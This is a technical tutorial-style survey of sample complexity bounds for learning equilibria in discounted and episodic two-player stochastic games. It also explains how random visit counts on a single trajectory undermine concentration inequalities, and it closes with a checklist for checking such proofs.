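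The error in a value is a sum of standard deviations, weighted by $\gamma^t$, so two adjustments remain. The square root is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality bounds an average of standard deviations by the square root of the average variance. Changing the weights from $\gamma^t$ to $\gamma^{2t}$ costs a factor of at most 2 under the root. The result is

$$(I-\gamma P^{\mu,\nu})^{-1}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V^{\mu,\nu})}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{4(1-\gamma)^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\gamma)^3}} .$$

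Lemma 4.3 of Zhang and colleagues has a bound twice as large, because it omits the factor of a quarter. Assuming the largest standard deviation at every step would give $1/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$ instead. Multiplying each by $\gamma\sqrt{2\log(\cdot)/N}$ and solving for N shows what the argument gains:

$$\frac{\gamma^2\log(\cdot)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{draws instead of}\quad\frac{\gamma^2\log(\cdot)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

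The ratio is $2(1-\gamma)$, so the variance argument saves a factor of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, before counting the smaller terms and what the next step adds.

### The absorbing game

The calculation above has a gap. Bernstein's inequality needs a function that does not depend on the draws, while the sum of variances needs a transition matrix and a value function from the same game. The simulation lemma exists in two forms, and neither meets both needs. One combines the estimated game's transition matrix with the true value, and the other combines the true matrix with the estimated value:

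$$Q^{\mu,\nu}-\hat Q^{\mu,\nu}=\gamma(I-\gamma P^{\mu,\nu})^{-1}(P-\hat P)\hat V^{\mu,\nu}.$$

Zhang and colleagues start from this second form, so they have to bound $(P-\hat P)\hat V^*$. This is hard because $\hat V^*$ depends on $\hat P$. If the draws from a triple land in a good state more often than expected, they also raise $\hat V^*$, so the errors in $\hat P$ and $\hat V^*$ can reinforce each other.

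Their solution adapts a technique that Agarwal, Kakade and Yang introduced for problems with a single decision maker. For a state $s$ and a number $u$, they construct an absorbing game by replacing $s$ in the estimated game with a state that play can never leave and that gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)u$ at every step, so that its value is $u$. The value function of this game, $\hat V^*_{s,u}$, does not depend on the samples drawn in state $s$, so it is independent of $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ for all actions $a$ and $b$. Bernstein's inequality then applies to it.

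If $u$ equals $\hat V^*(s)$, the replacement leaves the value of every state unchanged, because $\hat V^*$ still solves Shapley's equation everywhere. For example, the two-state game from earlier has values of about 0.747 and 0.931 with exact transitions. If state 2 becomes absorbing with $u=0.931$, state 1 keeps the value 0.747. With $u=0.8$, the value of state 1 drops to 0.707. The only triple with a random next state belongs to state 2, so the value of state 1 in the absorbing game no longer depends on chance.

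The right $u$ depends on the draws, so the proof cannot use it directly. It uses a grid of about $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ evenly spaced numbers around $V^*(s)$, covering the interval in which $\hat V^*(s)$ lies according to Hoeffding's bound. The grid does not depend on the draws because $V^*(s)$ is fixed. Dividing δ among the grid points makes Bernstein's inequality hold for all of them at once. One grid point is close to $\hat V^*(s)$, and changing $u$ changes each state's value by at most the same amount. In the example, $u$ fell by 0.131 and the value of state 1 fell by only 0.040.

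The grid affects the sample size mainly through the logarithm. In the game with 10 states and four actions per player, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the grid raises the logarithm from 8.8 to 15.4. The learner does not need to build the absorbing games or know the grid, because both are used only in the proof.

One mismatch is left. The bound contains the variance of $\hat V^*$ under the true transitions, and the variance equation requires the variance of the true value. The standard deviations of the two differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, which is the error that the proof is trying to bound. If $x$ is that error, the argument arrives at an inequality of the form

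$$x\le(\text{main term})+\alpha x,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(16SAB/((1-\gamma)^2\delta)\big)}{N}} .$$

When α is at most 1/2, $x$ is at most twice the main term. Keeping α this small requires N to be at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, whatever the accuracy.

### The two theorems for discounted games

Theorem 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues concerns values. Suppose that the solver returns a pair $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ whose value in the estimated game is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the equilibrium value. If $0<\varepsilon\le(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}$ and

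$$N\ge\frac{c\,\gamma\log\big(c\,SAB\,(1-\gamma)^{-2}\delta^{-1}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least 1−δ

$$\|\hat Q^{\hat\mu,\hat\nu}-Q^*\|\le\varepsilon+\frac{9\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The true Q function of the policy pair is within $2\varepsilon/3+5\gamma\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, but one player may still gain much more than $\varepsilon$ by switching policies.

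Theorem 3.6 excludes such gains. It requires each returned strategy to guarantee its player within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the equilibrium value in the estimated game. It also requires the solver to be smooth, with a constant C explained below. For the same range of ε, and with

$$N\ge\frac{c\,\gamma\log\big(c(C+1)SAB\,(1-\gamma)^{-4}\delta^{-1}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

the pair is a $2\tilde\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where $\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon+4\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}/(1-\gamma)$. A learner who wants an ε-Nash pair must therefore halve ε in the formula, which takes four times as many draws.

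The upper limit on ε follows from the condition on α. Setting $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}$ in the sample size gives order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the smallest N for which the argument works. The limit is about 3.2 at γ = 0.9, where values can reach 10, and about 32 at γ = 0.999, where they can reach 1,000. So at γ = 0.999 the theorems do not cover ε = 100, a tenth of the range. A learner who would accept that error has to use the sample size for ε = 32, which is ten times what the formula would give for ε = 100. For single decision makers, Li and colleagues removed this limit in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues expected the improvement to carry over to games.

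The paper does not give the value of c. At γ = 0.9, the third power of 1/(1 − γ) is only ten times smaller than the fourth, so a moderately large c could cancel the advantage. For short horizons, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is safer for computing the number of draws, since all its constants are known.

### Why the solver has to be smooth

For strategies, the proof must also bound $(P-\hat P)V^{\hat\mu,*}$, where $V^{\hat\mu,*}$ is what $\hat\mu$ guarantees in the true game. This function depends on the draws because $\hat\mu$ does. The absorbing game helps again, but now nearly equal values of $u$ must lead to nearly equal strategies, which an ordinary solver does not ensure. If one player chooses between actions worth 5.000 and 5.001, the exact solution always picks the second, but lowering the second action's estimate by 0.002 switches the solution to the first.

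A smooth solver avoids such jumps. If two estimated games have equilibrium Q functions $\hat Q_1^*$ and $\hat Q_2^*$, the strategies that the solver returns for them must satisfy, in every state,

$$\|\hat\mu_1(\cdot\mid s)-\hat\mu_2(\cdot\mid s)\|_{TV}\le C\,\|\hat Q_1^*-\hat Q_2^*\| ,$$

and likewise for the second player. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two strategies assign to any set of actions.

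One way to satisfy the condition is to add a small bonus for randomising when solving the matrix game in each state. If the bonus is τ times the entropy of the player's mixed strategy, C is of order 1/τ. The resulting strategy loses at most $\tau\log(AB)$ per step, which counts towards $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$. In the ten-state game with γ = 0.9, setting τ = 0.00009 keeps the term $4\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}/(1-\gamma)$ below 0.1 and makes C around 11,000. The sample size depends on C only through its logarithm, so the number of draws grows by about half (ignoring c inside the logarithm).

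The condition is therefore easy to meet when one can choose the solver. It matters more when checking a bound for an existing program, because the exact linear-programming solution from the plug-in method does not meet it. If the program uses that solution, the theorem's third-power bound does not apply, but the corollary's fifth-power bound still does after the corollary's extra matrix-game step.

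### Games with episodes

Later results for games with a fixed number of steps do not need the smoothness condition. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) studies robust games, in which each player guards against the worst transition probabilities within some distance σ of the true ones. Its method can use any routine that computes an equilibrium of the payoff matrices in each state. For two players, the total sample size is of order $SAB\,H^4/\varepsilon^2$ if the smaller of their σ values is at most about 1/H. The theorem requires σ to be positive but allows it to be arbitrarily small.

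Chen and colleagues cite both this paper and Zhang's for Theorem 7.6, their plug-in theorem for ordinary games with episodes of length $H$. It requires about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ draws per triple and step, with no smoothness condition. It holds for $\varepsilon\le\sqrt H$, where $\sqrt H$ corresponds to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}$, so the range of accuracy is no wider than before. Their Theorem 7.7 covers all $\varepsilon$ up to $H$, but for a different method that chooses where to sample as it goes.

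Theorem 7.6 and the result for robust games do not settle the discounted case, because both concern episodic games, where the dependence problem is much easier. In an episodic game, the learner draws separate samples for each step and solves the game backwards from the last step. The values and strategies for steps $h+1$ to $H$ depend only on the samples for those steps, so they are independent of the samples for step $h$, even when the solver jumps between strategies. In a discounted game, the learner uses the same estimate $\hat P$ at every step, so this independence is lost.

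Theorem 7.6 also yields a sample bound for discounted games. If H is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a suitable logarithm, payoffs after the first H steps are negligible, so a learner can truncate the game there and draw separate samples for each step. The total number of samples per triple is then $H\cdot H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon, up to logarithms. This improves on the corollary's fifth power and requires no smooth solver, but the strategies depend on the step as well as the state.

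### Why no method can go below the third power

The lower bound comes from a simple example in which one state gives a reward of 1 at each step. Play remains in that state with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The value of the first state is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. When $p = \gamma$, play stays there for about one effective horizon on average.

A learner who wants the value to within ε must estimate $p$ very accurately. Near $p=\gamma$, a change in $p$ alters the value by roughly $1/(4(1-\gamma)^2)$ times as much, so an error of ε corresponds to a difference of about $4(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$ in $p$. Each draw is a yes-or-no outcome with variance $p(1-p)$, or about $1-\gamma$. To tell the two probabilities apart, the learner needs on the order of

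$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\big(4(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon\big)^2}=\frac{1}{16(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

draws. At γ = 0.99 the value is 50.25, and lowering it by 1 takes a change in $p$ from 0.99 to about 0.98959. After some 59,000 draws, the standard error of the estimate is only as small as that difference.

This example also has much of the variance that the upper bound allows. While play is in the state that gives reward, the variance of the next state's value is about 25 at γ = 0.99, which is half the limit on the average variance per step. The uncertainty is spread over the whole horizon instead of being resolved in one step.

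Azar and colleagues proved the lower bound for single decision makers in 2013. It also applies to games, since decision processes are a special case. In their version, Zhang and colleagues give each pair of actions its own copy of the paying state, and the possible games differ in the value of $p$ in one copy. The number of copies a learner must test depends on A, B and whether it knows the payoffs, but testing each copy takes $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ draws, up to constants and logarithms. The bound holds for all sufficiently small ε and δ.

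### Turn-based games

If only one player acts in each state, as in chess, strategies can be learned without a smooth solver from a number of draws that grows as the third power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved this for ε between 0 and 1 in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*. With S states and A actions in each, their method uses on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ draws, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its computing time is proportional to the number of draws, and it stores only about one number per state and action.

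Such games always have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the method doesn't have to compute mixed ones. It is a form of Q-learning, which updates estimates of the Q function directly from the draws, whereas a plug-in method would first build an estimated game. Sidford and colleagues arrange the updates so that the values and strategies improve monotonically for both players, which lets them reuse a proof for single decision makers. An obvious alternative is to fix one player's strategy, solve the other's decision problem and repeat. Under the best analysis they knew of, that approach requires solving on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decision problems, which would raise the sample size again.

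When players move simultaneously, the third power is still the right target, but the guarantee depends on the solver. The table gives the number of draws per triple times ε², omitting constants and logarithms. In turn-based games, a triple is just a state and one action.

| Goal and method | Power of 1/(1−γ) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method, per triple tested | 3 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
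| Game value, variance argument | 3 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Strategies, smooth solver | 3 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Strategies, turn-based game | 3 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Game value, Hoeffding's inequality | 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Strategies that depend on the step, cut-off game | 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Strategies, any solver, through the corollary | 5 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

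## Why random visit counts break the usual concentration argument, and how to repair it

All the sample sizes so far assume simulator access, with N fixed in advance. Without a simulator, a learner in a discounted problem gets a single trajectory that never restarts. He, Zhou and Gu (2020) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* that any two states or actions on this trajectory are dependent.

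Given N(s, a, b) = n, the n observed next states are generally not independent draws from $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$, so the old proofs can't be repaired by conditioning on the count and applying Hoeffding's inequality with this n. The final count depends on the next states because each one affects whether play returns to the triple.

### A triple that play leaves for good

For example, a run might start in a state where each player has only one action. From there, play returns to the same state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves for good, which ends the run. The learner estimates the return probability as the fraction of visits followed by a return.

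| Visits N | Probability | Observed next states | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | leave | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | return, leave | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | return, return, leave | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | nine returns, then leave | 9/10 |

Given N = n, the estimate is exactly (n−1)/n. Nothing about it is random any more, whereas n independent draws would still vary. The overall mean is also wrong:

$$\sum_{n\ge1}2^{-n}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=1-\ln 2\approx 0.31 .$$

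Averaging the estimates from many independent runs doesn't help, because that average also converges to 0.31. Pooling the runs works because a run has two visits and one return on average, so total returns divided by total visits converges to 1/2.

For N = 20 visits and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the error to 0.30. But whenever N = 20, the error is 0.45, so the bound fails with conditional probability 1. Exactly 20 visits occur in only about one in a million runs, however. Over all runs, the error exceeds Hoeffding's bound for the observed count only when N is at least 12, which has probability 1/2,048. A correct proof therefore bounds the joint probability of a large error and a particular count, which can be tiny even when the conditional probability of a large error given that count is 1.

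Putting the random count into Hoeffding's formula is harmless in this example, but not in general. Suppose that a triple with a fair-coin transition keeps recurring, and that an opponent who knows the game watches the learner's running average. The opponent steers play away from the triple for good as soon as the error exceeds Hoeffding's bound for the current count. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n fair coin tosses differs from 1/2 by almost $\sqrt{\log\log n/(2n)}$ infinitely often. Hoeffding's bound, $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, has a constant in place of $\log\log n$, so with probability 1 the error eventually exceeds it and the opponent leaves the learner with a misleading average. However, $\log\log n$ grows so slowly that a slightly wider bound is enough to prevent this.

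### Accuracy and count are separate questions

Let $\bar V_n$ be the average of a fixed function $V$ over the next states that followed the triple's first n visits, and let $PV$ be its true mean. Let $r(n)$ be an error bound that shrinks as n grows. For any threshold m,

$$\Pr\big(|\bar V_N-PV|>r(m)\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(N\ge1,\ |\bar V_N-PV|>r(N)\big)+\Pr(N<m).$$

The first term on the right concerns whether the average is accurate for whatever count occurs. The second concerns whether the count is large enough, which depends on how the trajectory mixes and needs a separate argument. In the example above, the chance of fewer than ten visits is 0.998, so even a perfect bound on the first term would leave the learner with too few data for a good estimate.

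Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, organise their whole proof around this split. They estimate transition probabilities from one recorded run in which the controls may depend on the entire history. A game is a special case, with the AB pairs of actions as the controls. For each triple, they write

$$\Pr(\text{error}>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{n=n_{\rm low}}^{n_{\rm high}}\Pr(\text{error}>\varepsilon,\ N=n)+\Pr\big(N\notin[n_{\rm low},n_{\rm high}]\big).$$

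Each term of the sum is a joint probability. The first theorem therefore requires the larger of two run lengths. One grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and makes the averages accurate, while the other doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ and keeps the counts within their range.

### Writing each triple's next states on a list

The simplest way to bound the joint probabilities is to imagine that the next states are drawn before play begins. Each triple $(s,a,b)$ has its own infinite list of independent draws from $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$. At the $i$-th visit to a triple, play moves to the $i$-th state on its list.

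The history up to any moment depends only on list entries that play has already used, so the next entry is independent of that history and has the right distribution. Banerjee and colleagues prove by induction that the resulting trajectory has the same distribution as the original one. Chen and colleagues use the same device for online learning in episodes, drawing K next states in advance for every state, action and step. Each visit then takes one that is still unused.

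In the example above, the list is a sequence of fair coin tosses and N is the position of the first "leave". Because the tosses determine N, the first N entries can't be treated as N independent tosses in the way that the first ten entries can be treated as ten.

For each fixed n, the first n entries of a list are independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. On a run of T transitions, the count is at most T. Dividing δ among all SAB triples and all T possible counts shows that, with probability at least 1−δ,

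$$|\bar V_n-PV|\le V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\,SAB\,T/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every triple and every } n\le T .$$

The bound holds for all counts at once, so it holds for the count that occurs, however it arose. The players may use the whole history and private randomness, as long as their choices do not depend on unused entries. The function $V$ must still be fixed before the data are collected, as under simulator access.

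The T inside the logarithm makes the bound looser. For one triple with $V_{\max}=1$, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.051 if the count is fixed in advance and 0.098 if it allows for counts up to a million. The learner needs about 3,600 visits instead of 1,000 to bring the bound back to 0.051.

Allowing for more possible counts increases the required visits by a smaller factor when the logarithm is already large. In the game with 10 states and four actions per player, with δ = 0.05, allowing for a million counts raises the logarithm from 8.8 to 22.6, which multiplies the visits needed per triple by 2.6. If the learner controls the error in whole transition rows, the logarithmic term also includes $S\log2$, and the factor is only 1.9.

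You can often tell from the logarithm in a bound that the proof has taken this step. The theorem of He and colleagues for a single decision maker uses confidence bounds that must hold at every time step of the run, and it contains $\log(40SAT^3\log^2T/(\delta(1-\gamma)^2))$. With 10 states, 16 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a million time steps, this logarithm is about 63, and the factor $T^3$ contributes 41 of that.

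For whole rows, one detail is easy to get wrong. Let the error be the total absolute difference between an estimated row and the true one. After n draws, its expected value is at most $\sqrt{S/n}$, and it exceeds its expected value by x or more with probability at most $\exp(-nx^2/2)$. Adding up the joint probabilities for all counts from $n_{\rm low}$ to $n_{\rm high}$ gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{error}>\varepsilon,\ n_{\rm low}\le N\le n_{\rm high}\big)\le T\exp\Big(-\frac{n_{\rm low}}2\max\Big\{0,\ \varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{S}{n_{\rm low}}}\Big\}^2\Big).$$

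Proposition 1 of Banerjee and colleagues mistakenly has $n_{\rm high}$ instead of $n_{\rm low}$ under the inner root. Suppose there are 10,000 states, one action per player, and a next state that is always uniformly distributed. In 10 million steps, play visits each state about 1,000 times. An estimated row then gives positive probability to at most about a tenth of the states, so its error is around 1.8 or more. But with ε = 1, $n_{\rm low}=800$ and $n_{\rm high}$ just under 10 million, the printed formula puts the probability of an error above 1 below $10^{-100}$.

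With the correct root, each triple needs on the order of $S/\varepsilon^2$ visits. If play returns to every triple within $R$ steps on average, the accuracy part of the run length is of order $SR/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The printed theorem has $R/\varepsilon^2$ instead. When $R$ is of order $SAB$, the corrected length is $S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the rate in the paper's introduction.

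### Visit times as stopping times

A proof can also follow the trajectory directly, without a list. Let $\tau_i$ be the time of the i-th visit to a triple $(s,a,b)$. Play up to step t determines whether this visit has happened by then, so $\tau_i$ is a stopping time. By the strong Markov property, the next state after $\tau_i$ has distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ given all play up to $\tau_i$.

The final visit count N depends on the future, since N = n means that play doesn't come back after the n-th visit. Conditioning on N therefore distorts the distribution of the next draw, which conditioning on the past would leave unchanged.

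For a fixed triple, define at each step

$$X_t=\mathbf 1\{(s_t,a_t,b_t)=(s,a,b)\}\,\big(V(s_{t+1})-PV\big).$$

Given the past, $X_t$ has mean zero, so the running sums form a martingale. The sum over T steps is $N(\bar V_N-PV)$. Chen and colleagues state two inequalities for such sums. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires constants $B_t$ with $|X_t|\le B_t$ and gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

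$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^T X_t\Big|\le\sqrt{2\sum_{t=1}^T B_t^2\,\log\frac2\delta}.$$

Nobody knows in advance at which steps the triple will occur, so $B_t$ has to be $V_{\max}$ at every step. Dividing by N gives

$$|\bar V_N-PV|\le \frac{V_{\max}}{N}\sqrt{2T\log\frac2\delta}.$$

This needs no union bound over counts, but it is very weak for a rare triple. If the triple occurs 1,000 times in 160,000 steps, $V_{\max}=1$ and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.30, which is larger than the range of $V$. Azuma's inequality works better for sums to which every step contributes.

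Freedman's inequality avoids the problem because it uses the variances of the steps that actually matter. A step at which the triple doesn't occur contributes no variance, so the cumulative conditional variance is $N\,\mathrm{Var}_{s,a,b}(V)$. It may be random. Let $K_0$ be $\log_2T$ rounded up, and write $\ell=\log(2K_0/\delta)$. Applied to this sum, the version that Chen and colleagues give becomes

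$$|\bar V_N-PV|\le\sqrt{\frac{8\,\ell}{N}\max\Big\{\mathrm{Var}_{s,a,b}(V),\frac{V_{\max}^2}{4N}\Big\}}+\frac{4V_{\max}\,\ell}{3N}.$$

The bound now depends on the run length T only through log log T, but its constants are larger. For N = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.140 when the variance is 1/4 and 0.037 when the variance is 0.01. Bernstein's inequality, combined with the list and a union bound over counts, gives about 0.111 and 0.032. So for a fixed function $V$, the list is the better choice even with a million possible counts.

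Martingales are useful when the function changes during play. Suppose the learner computes a new function $V_t$ before each step from the data collected so far. Given the past, $V_t(s_{t+1})-PV_t$ still has mean zero, so Freedman's inequality bounds the sum of these differences. It does not bound $(\hat P-P)V_t$ when the learner computes both $\hat P$ and $V_t$ from the same observations. Chen and colleagues treat the sums of these two quantities separately in their proofs for online learning and call the one with $\hat P$ the most challenging.

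### Bounds that hold at every count

The union over counts assumes that T is fixed in advance. That fails if, say, someone keeps collecting data until the estimates look good. The list argument can do without a maximum count if it divides δ unequally. Giving count n the share $\delta/(n(n+1))$ works, because these shares add up to δ. For one triple, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$|\bar V_n-PV|\le V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for all }n\ge1.$$

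Any union over counts is wasteful, because it treats the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 visits as if they could fail separately, when they are almost the same number. A better method follows the whole sequence at once. Let $S_n=n(\bar V_n-PV)$. By the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, for every number λ the quantity

$$L_n(\lambda)=\exp\Big(\lambda S_n-\frac{n\lambda^2V_{\max}^2}{8}\Big)$$

starts at 1 and never increases in expectation, given the past. Ville's inequality says that a nonnegative process of this kind has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. A single λ gives a good bound only near one value of n. Averaging $L_n(\lambda)$ over a normal distribution for λ, with mean zero and variance $4/(\kappa V_{\max}^2)$, keeps both properties and covers all n reasonably well. The integral has a closed form, and solving for $S_n$ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

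$$|\bar V_n-PV|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{2n}\sqrt{(n+\kappa)\log\frac{n+\kappa}{\kappa\,\delta^2}}\qquad\text{for all }n\ge1.$$

The constant κ can be any positive number chosen before the data are collected. When δ = 0.01, κ = 85 makes the bound nearly as tight as possible around n = 1,000. The table compares the bounds for this δ, a single triple and $V_{\max}=1$.

| Visits n | Count fixed in advance | Union over counts up to a million | Shares δ/(n(n+1)) | Average over λ, κ = 85 |
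|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 | 0.0041 | 0.0022 |

At 1,000 visits, the averaged bound holds for every count and requires only about 20% more data than a bound for a fixed count, while the plain union over counts requires 260% more. The averaged bound is therefore better for calculating an actual number of samples. In a theorem that ignores logarithmic factors, the difference disappears and the union is easier to check. To cover many triples, the learner can divide δ among them and apply any of these bounds to each.

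### Fixing the count after all

The learner can also restore a fixed count by choosing m in advance and discarding all visits to the triple after the first m. The samples it keeps are the first m entries of the triple's list, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without an extra logarithm. The estimate fails only if the average of these samples falls outside Hoeffding's bound or if play reaches the triple fewer than m times, so the probability of failure is at most $\delta+\Pr(N<m)$.

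Adding the two probabilities is essential because, given N ≥ m, the first m next states cannot be treated as independent draws. In the coin-toss example, N ≥ 2 means that the first toss was a return, so the average of the first two tosses has a conditional mean of 3/4.

Which visits the learner keeps also matters. In that example, the first visit leads to a return with probability 1/2. If the learner instead picks one of the N visits at random, the probability is 0.31, the same wrong number as before, because random subsampling doesn't remove the dependence between the count and the outcomes.

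A good value of m may be hard to guess. If the episodes are independent and the strategies don't change, the learner can split the data into two halves, set m slightly below the number of visits in one half, and use the first m visits in the other. Because the halves are independent, m can be treated as a constant when analyzing the second half. For example, suppose an episode contains at most one visit to the triple and each half has about 1,000 visits. The two counts then typically differ by about 45, so m = 800 leaves a margin of more than four standard deviations. With δ = 0.01, the error bound is 0.058. The averaged bound with κ = 85 uses all 2,000 visits and gives 0.040.

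Splitting is therefore a poor choice if the random count is the only difficulty, but it can also handle a function $V$ that depends on data. If the learner computes $V$ from one half of the data and estimates the transitions from the other, $V$ is fixed relative to the draws used in the estimate. The halves of one long trajectory are not independent, but if the strategies don't change, a gap of several mixing times between the halves makes them nearly independent.

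Chen and colleagues describe an online algorithm that uses batches of fixed sizes. For each state, action and step, it updates its estimate only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, and it uses only the visits since the previous update, so the batches contain 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ... visits. A million episodes produce only about 20 batches for each state, action and step, so a union bound over batches adds far less to the logarithm than one over a million counts. But the current estimate uses only between a quarter and a half of all visits. After 1,000 visits it uses 256, and for δ = 0.01 the error bound is 0.127, compared with 0.098 when using all the visits and a union bound over counts.

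For a fixed $V$, then, the batches would not be worth using. The algorithm needs them because its value estimates depend on the visit counts at later steps, so the proof must take a union bound over all combinations of counts. If the estimates changed at every visit, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of episodes $K$. With batches, its logarithm grows only as $\log^2 K$.

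### When conditioning on the count is legitimate

Conditioning on the count is correct when the next states cannot influence it. This holds under simulator access with preset numbers of draws. It also holds for a data set of independent records, each made by picking a triple at random and drawing one next state from it, because the next states are still independent draws from the right distributions once all the triples are known.

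Conditioning on a triple's final visit count is valid for independent episodes if the strategies never change and the learner makes a separate estimate for each step of the episode. A triple can then occur at step h at most once per episode, and the next state can't affect whether it occurred because it comes afterward. If the learner pools visits from different steps, a next state can lead back to the same triple within the episode. If the players revise their strategies between episodes, a next state in one episode can affect the counts in later ones. In both cases, conditioning on the final count is no longer valid.

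The case is more delicate when transitions do not depend on the state or the actions. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies symmetric games with H steps in which the learner sees the opponent's actions but never the payoffs. The learner's goal is to keep its total expected payoff over K episodes close to zero, the value of the game. The paper shows that, against a suitable opponent, this total's expected distance from zero is at least of order $A\sqrt{KSH}$, where S is the total number of states across all steps.

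A game with uniform transitions shows where this rate comes from. If each step has S/H states and the next state is drawn uniformly, the players visit each state about KH/S times, whatever actions they choose. The state counts contain no information about actions or payoffs, so one can condition on them and treat each state as a separate repeated matrix game. With a single state and n rounds, the lower bound is of order $A\sqrt n$. Setting n = KH/S and summing over the S states gives $A\sqrt{KSH}$.

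This works for actions and payoffs, but on an unbroken run it does not work for next states. Suppose that a run visits three states, each independently equally likely to be 1 or 2. If state 1 occurs exactly once among the first two, their order is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 2, 1. The state after the visit is certainly 2 in the first case, but equally likely to be 1 or 2 in the second. Given one visit, the estimated probability of moving from state 1 to itself therefore has mean 1/4 instead of 1/2. This problem does not arise in games like those of Ablin and Cohen, where each state belongs to one step and cannot recur within an episode.

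### Checking a proof

A proof that treats a random count as fixed can still reach a correct conclusion. In their introduction to bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, Chen and colleagues treat a machine's average payoff after N plays as a normal variable with variance 1/N, although N depends on earlier payoffs. They conclude that each confidence bound fails in a given round with probability at most $\delta/T^2$. A union bound over the possible counts gives $\delta/T$ instead, which raises the final limit on the number of times the learner picks an inferior machine by less than two.

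The paper's proof for online learning in episodes also applies a fixed-count inequality at a random count, then takes a union bound over the K episodes. There are at most K possible counts, so a union bound over counts instead would cover the same number of events and give the same final probability.

For any proof based on visit counts, the following checks find most errors of this kind.

1. Find each count under a square root or in an exponent, and check whether it was fixed before the data. If not, look for a list of draws, a martingale or a bound for all counts.
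2. Wherever the proof conditions on N = n, ask whether a next state could have changed N. If it could, the proof must bound the joint probability instead.
3. Look inside the logarithm. A union over counts leaves the run length or the largest possible count there. If neither appears, the proof needs another reason why a random count is allowed.
4. If the count may lie anywhere in a range, make sure that the smallest value in the range determines the error.
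5. Check what multiplies $\hat P-P$. A function computed from the same data needs its own argument, such as absorbing games or data splitting, even if the treatment of the count is correct.
6. Find the lower bound on N. Without one, the theorem says only that the error is small if the triple happens to occur often.
7. If a step wrongly treats the count as fixed, redo it with a union over counts before rejecting the theorem. Often only a constant or a logarithm changes.

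## How long a single trajectory must run

In a single unbroken trajectory, the number of visits to each triple depends on how often that triple occurs in the long run and on how quickly play settles into its long-run pattern. A bound that holds for every visit count does not determine how large the counts will be.

### The chain of triples

Suppose that both players follow fixed stationary strategies $\mu$ and $\nu$. After the triple $(s,a,b)$, the next triple is $(s',a',b')$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\mu(a'\mid s')\,\nu(b'\mid s')$, whatever happened earlier. The triples therefore form a Markov chain. If play can get from any triple to any other and has no fixed rhythm, the chain has a single long-run distribution,

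$$\rho(s,a,b)=\rho(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)\,\nu(b\mid s),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the long-run share of steps spent in state $s$. The minimum occupancy $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest of these SAB numbers. Play returns to the rarest triple every $1/\mu_{\min}$ steps on average.

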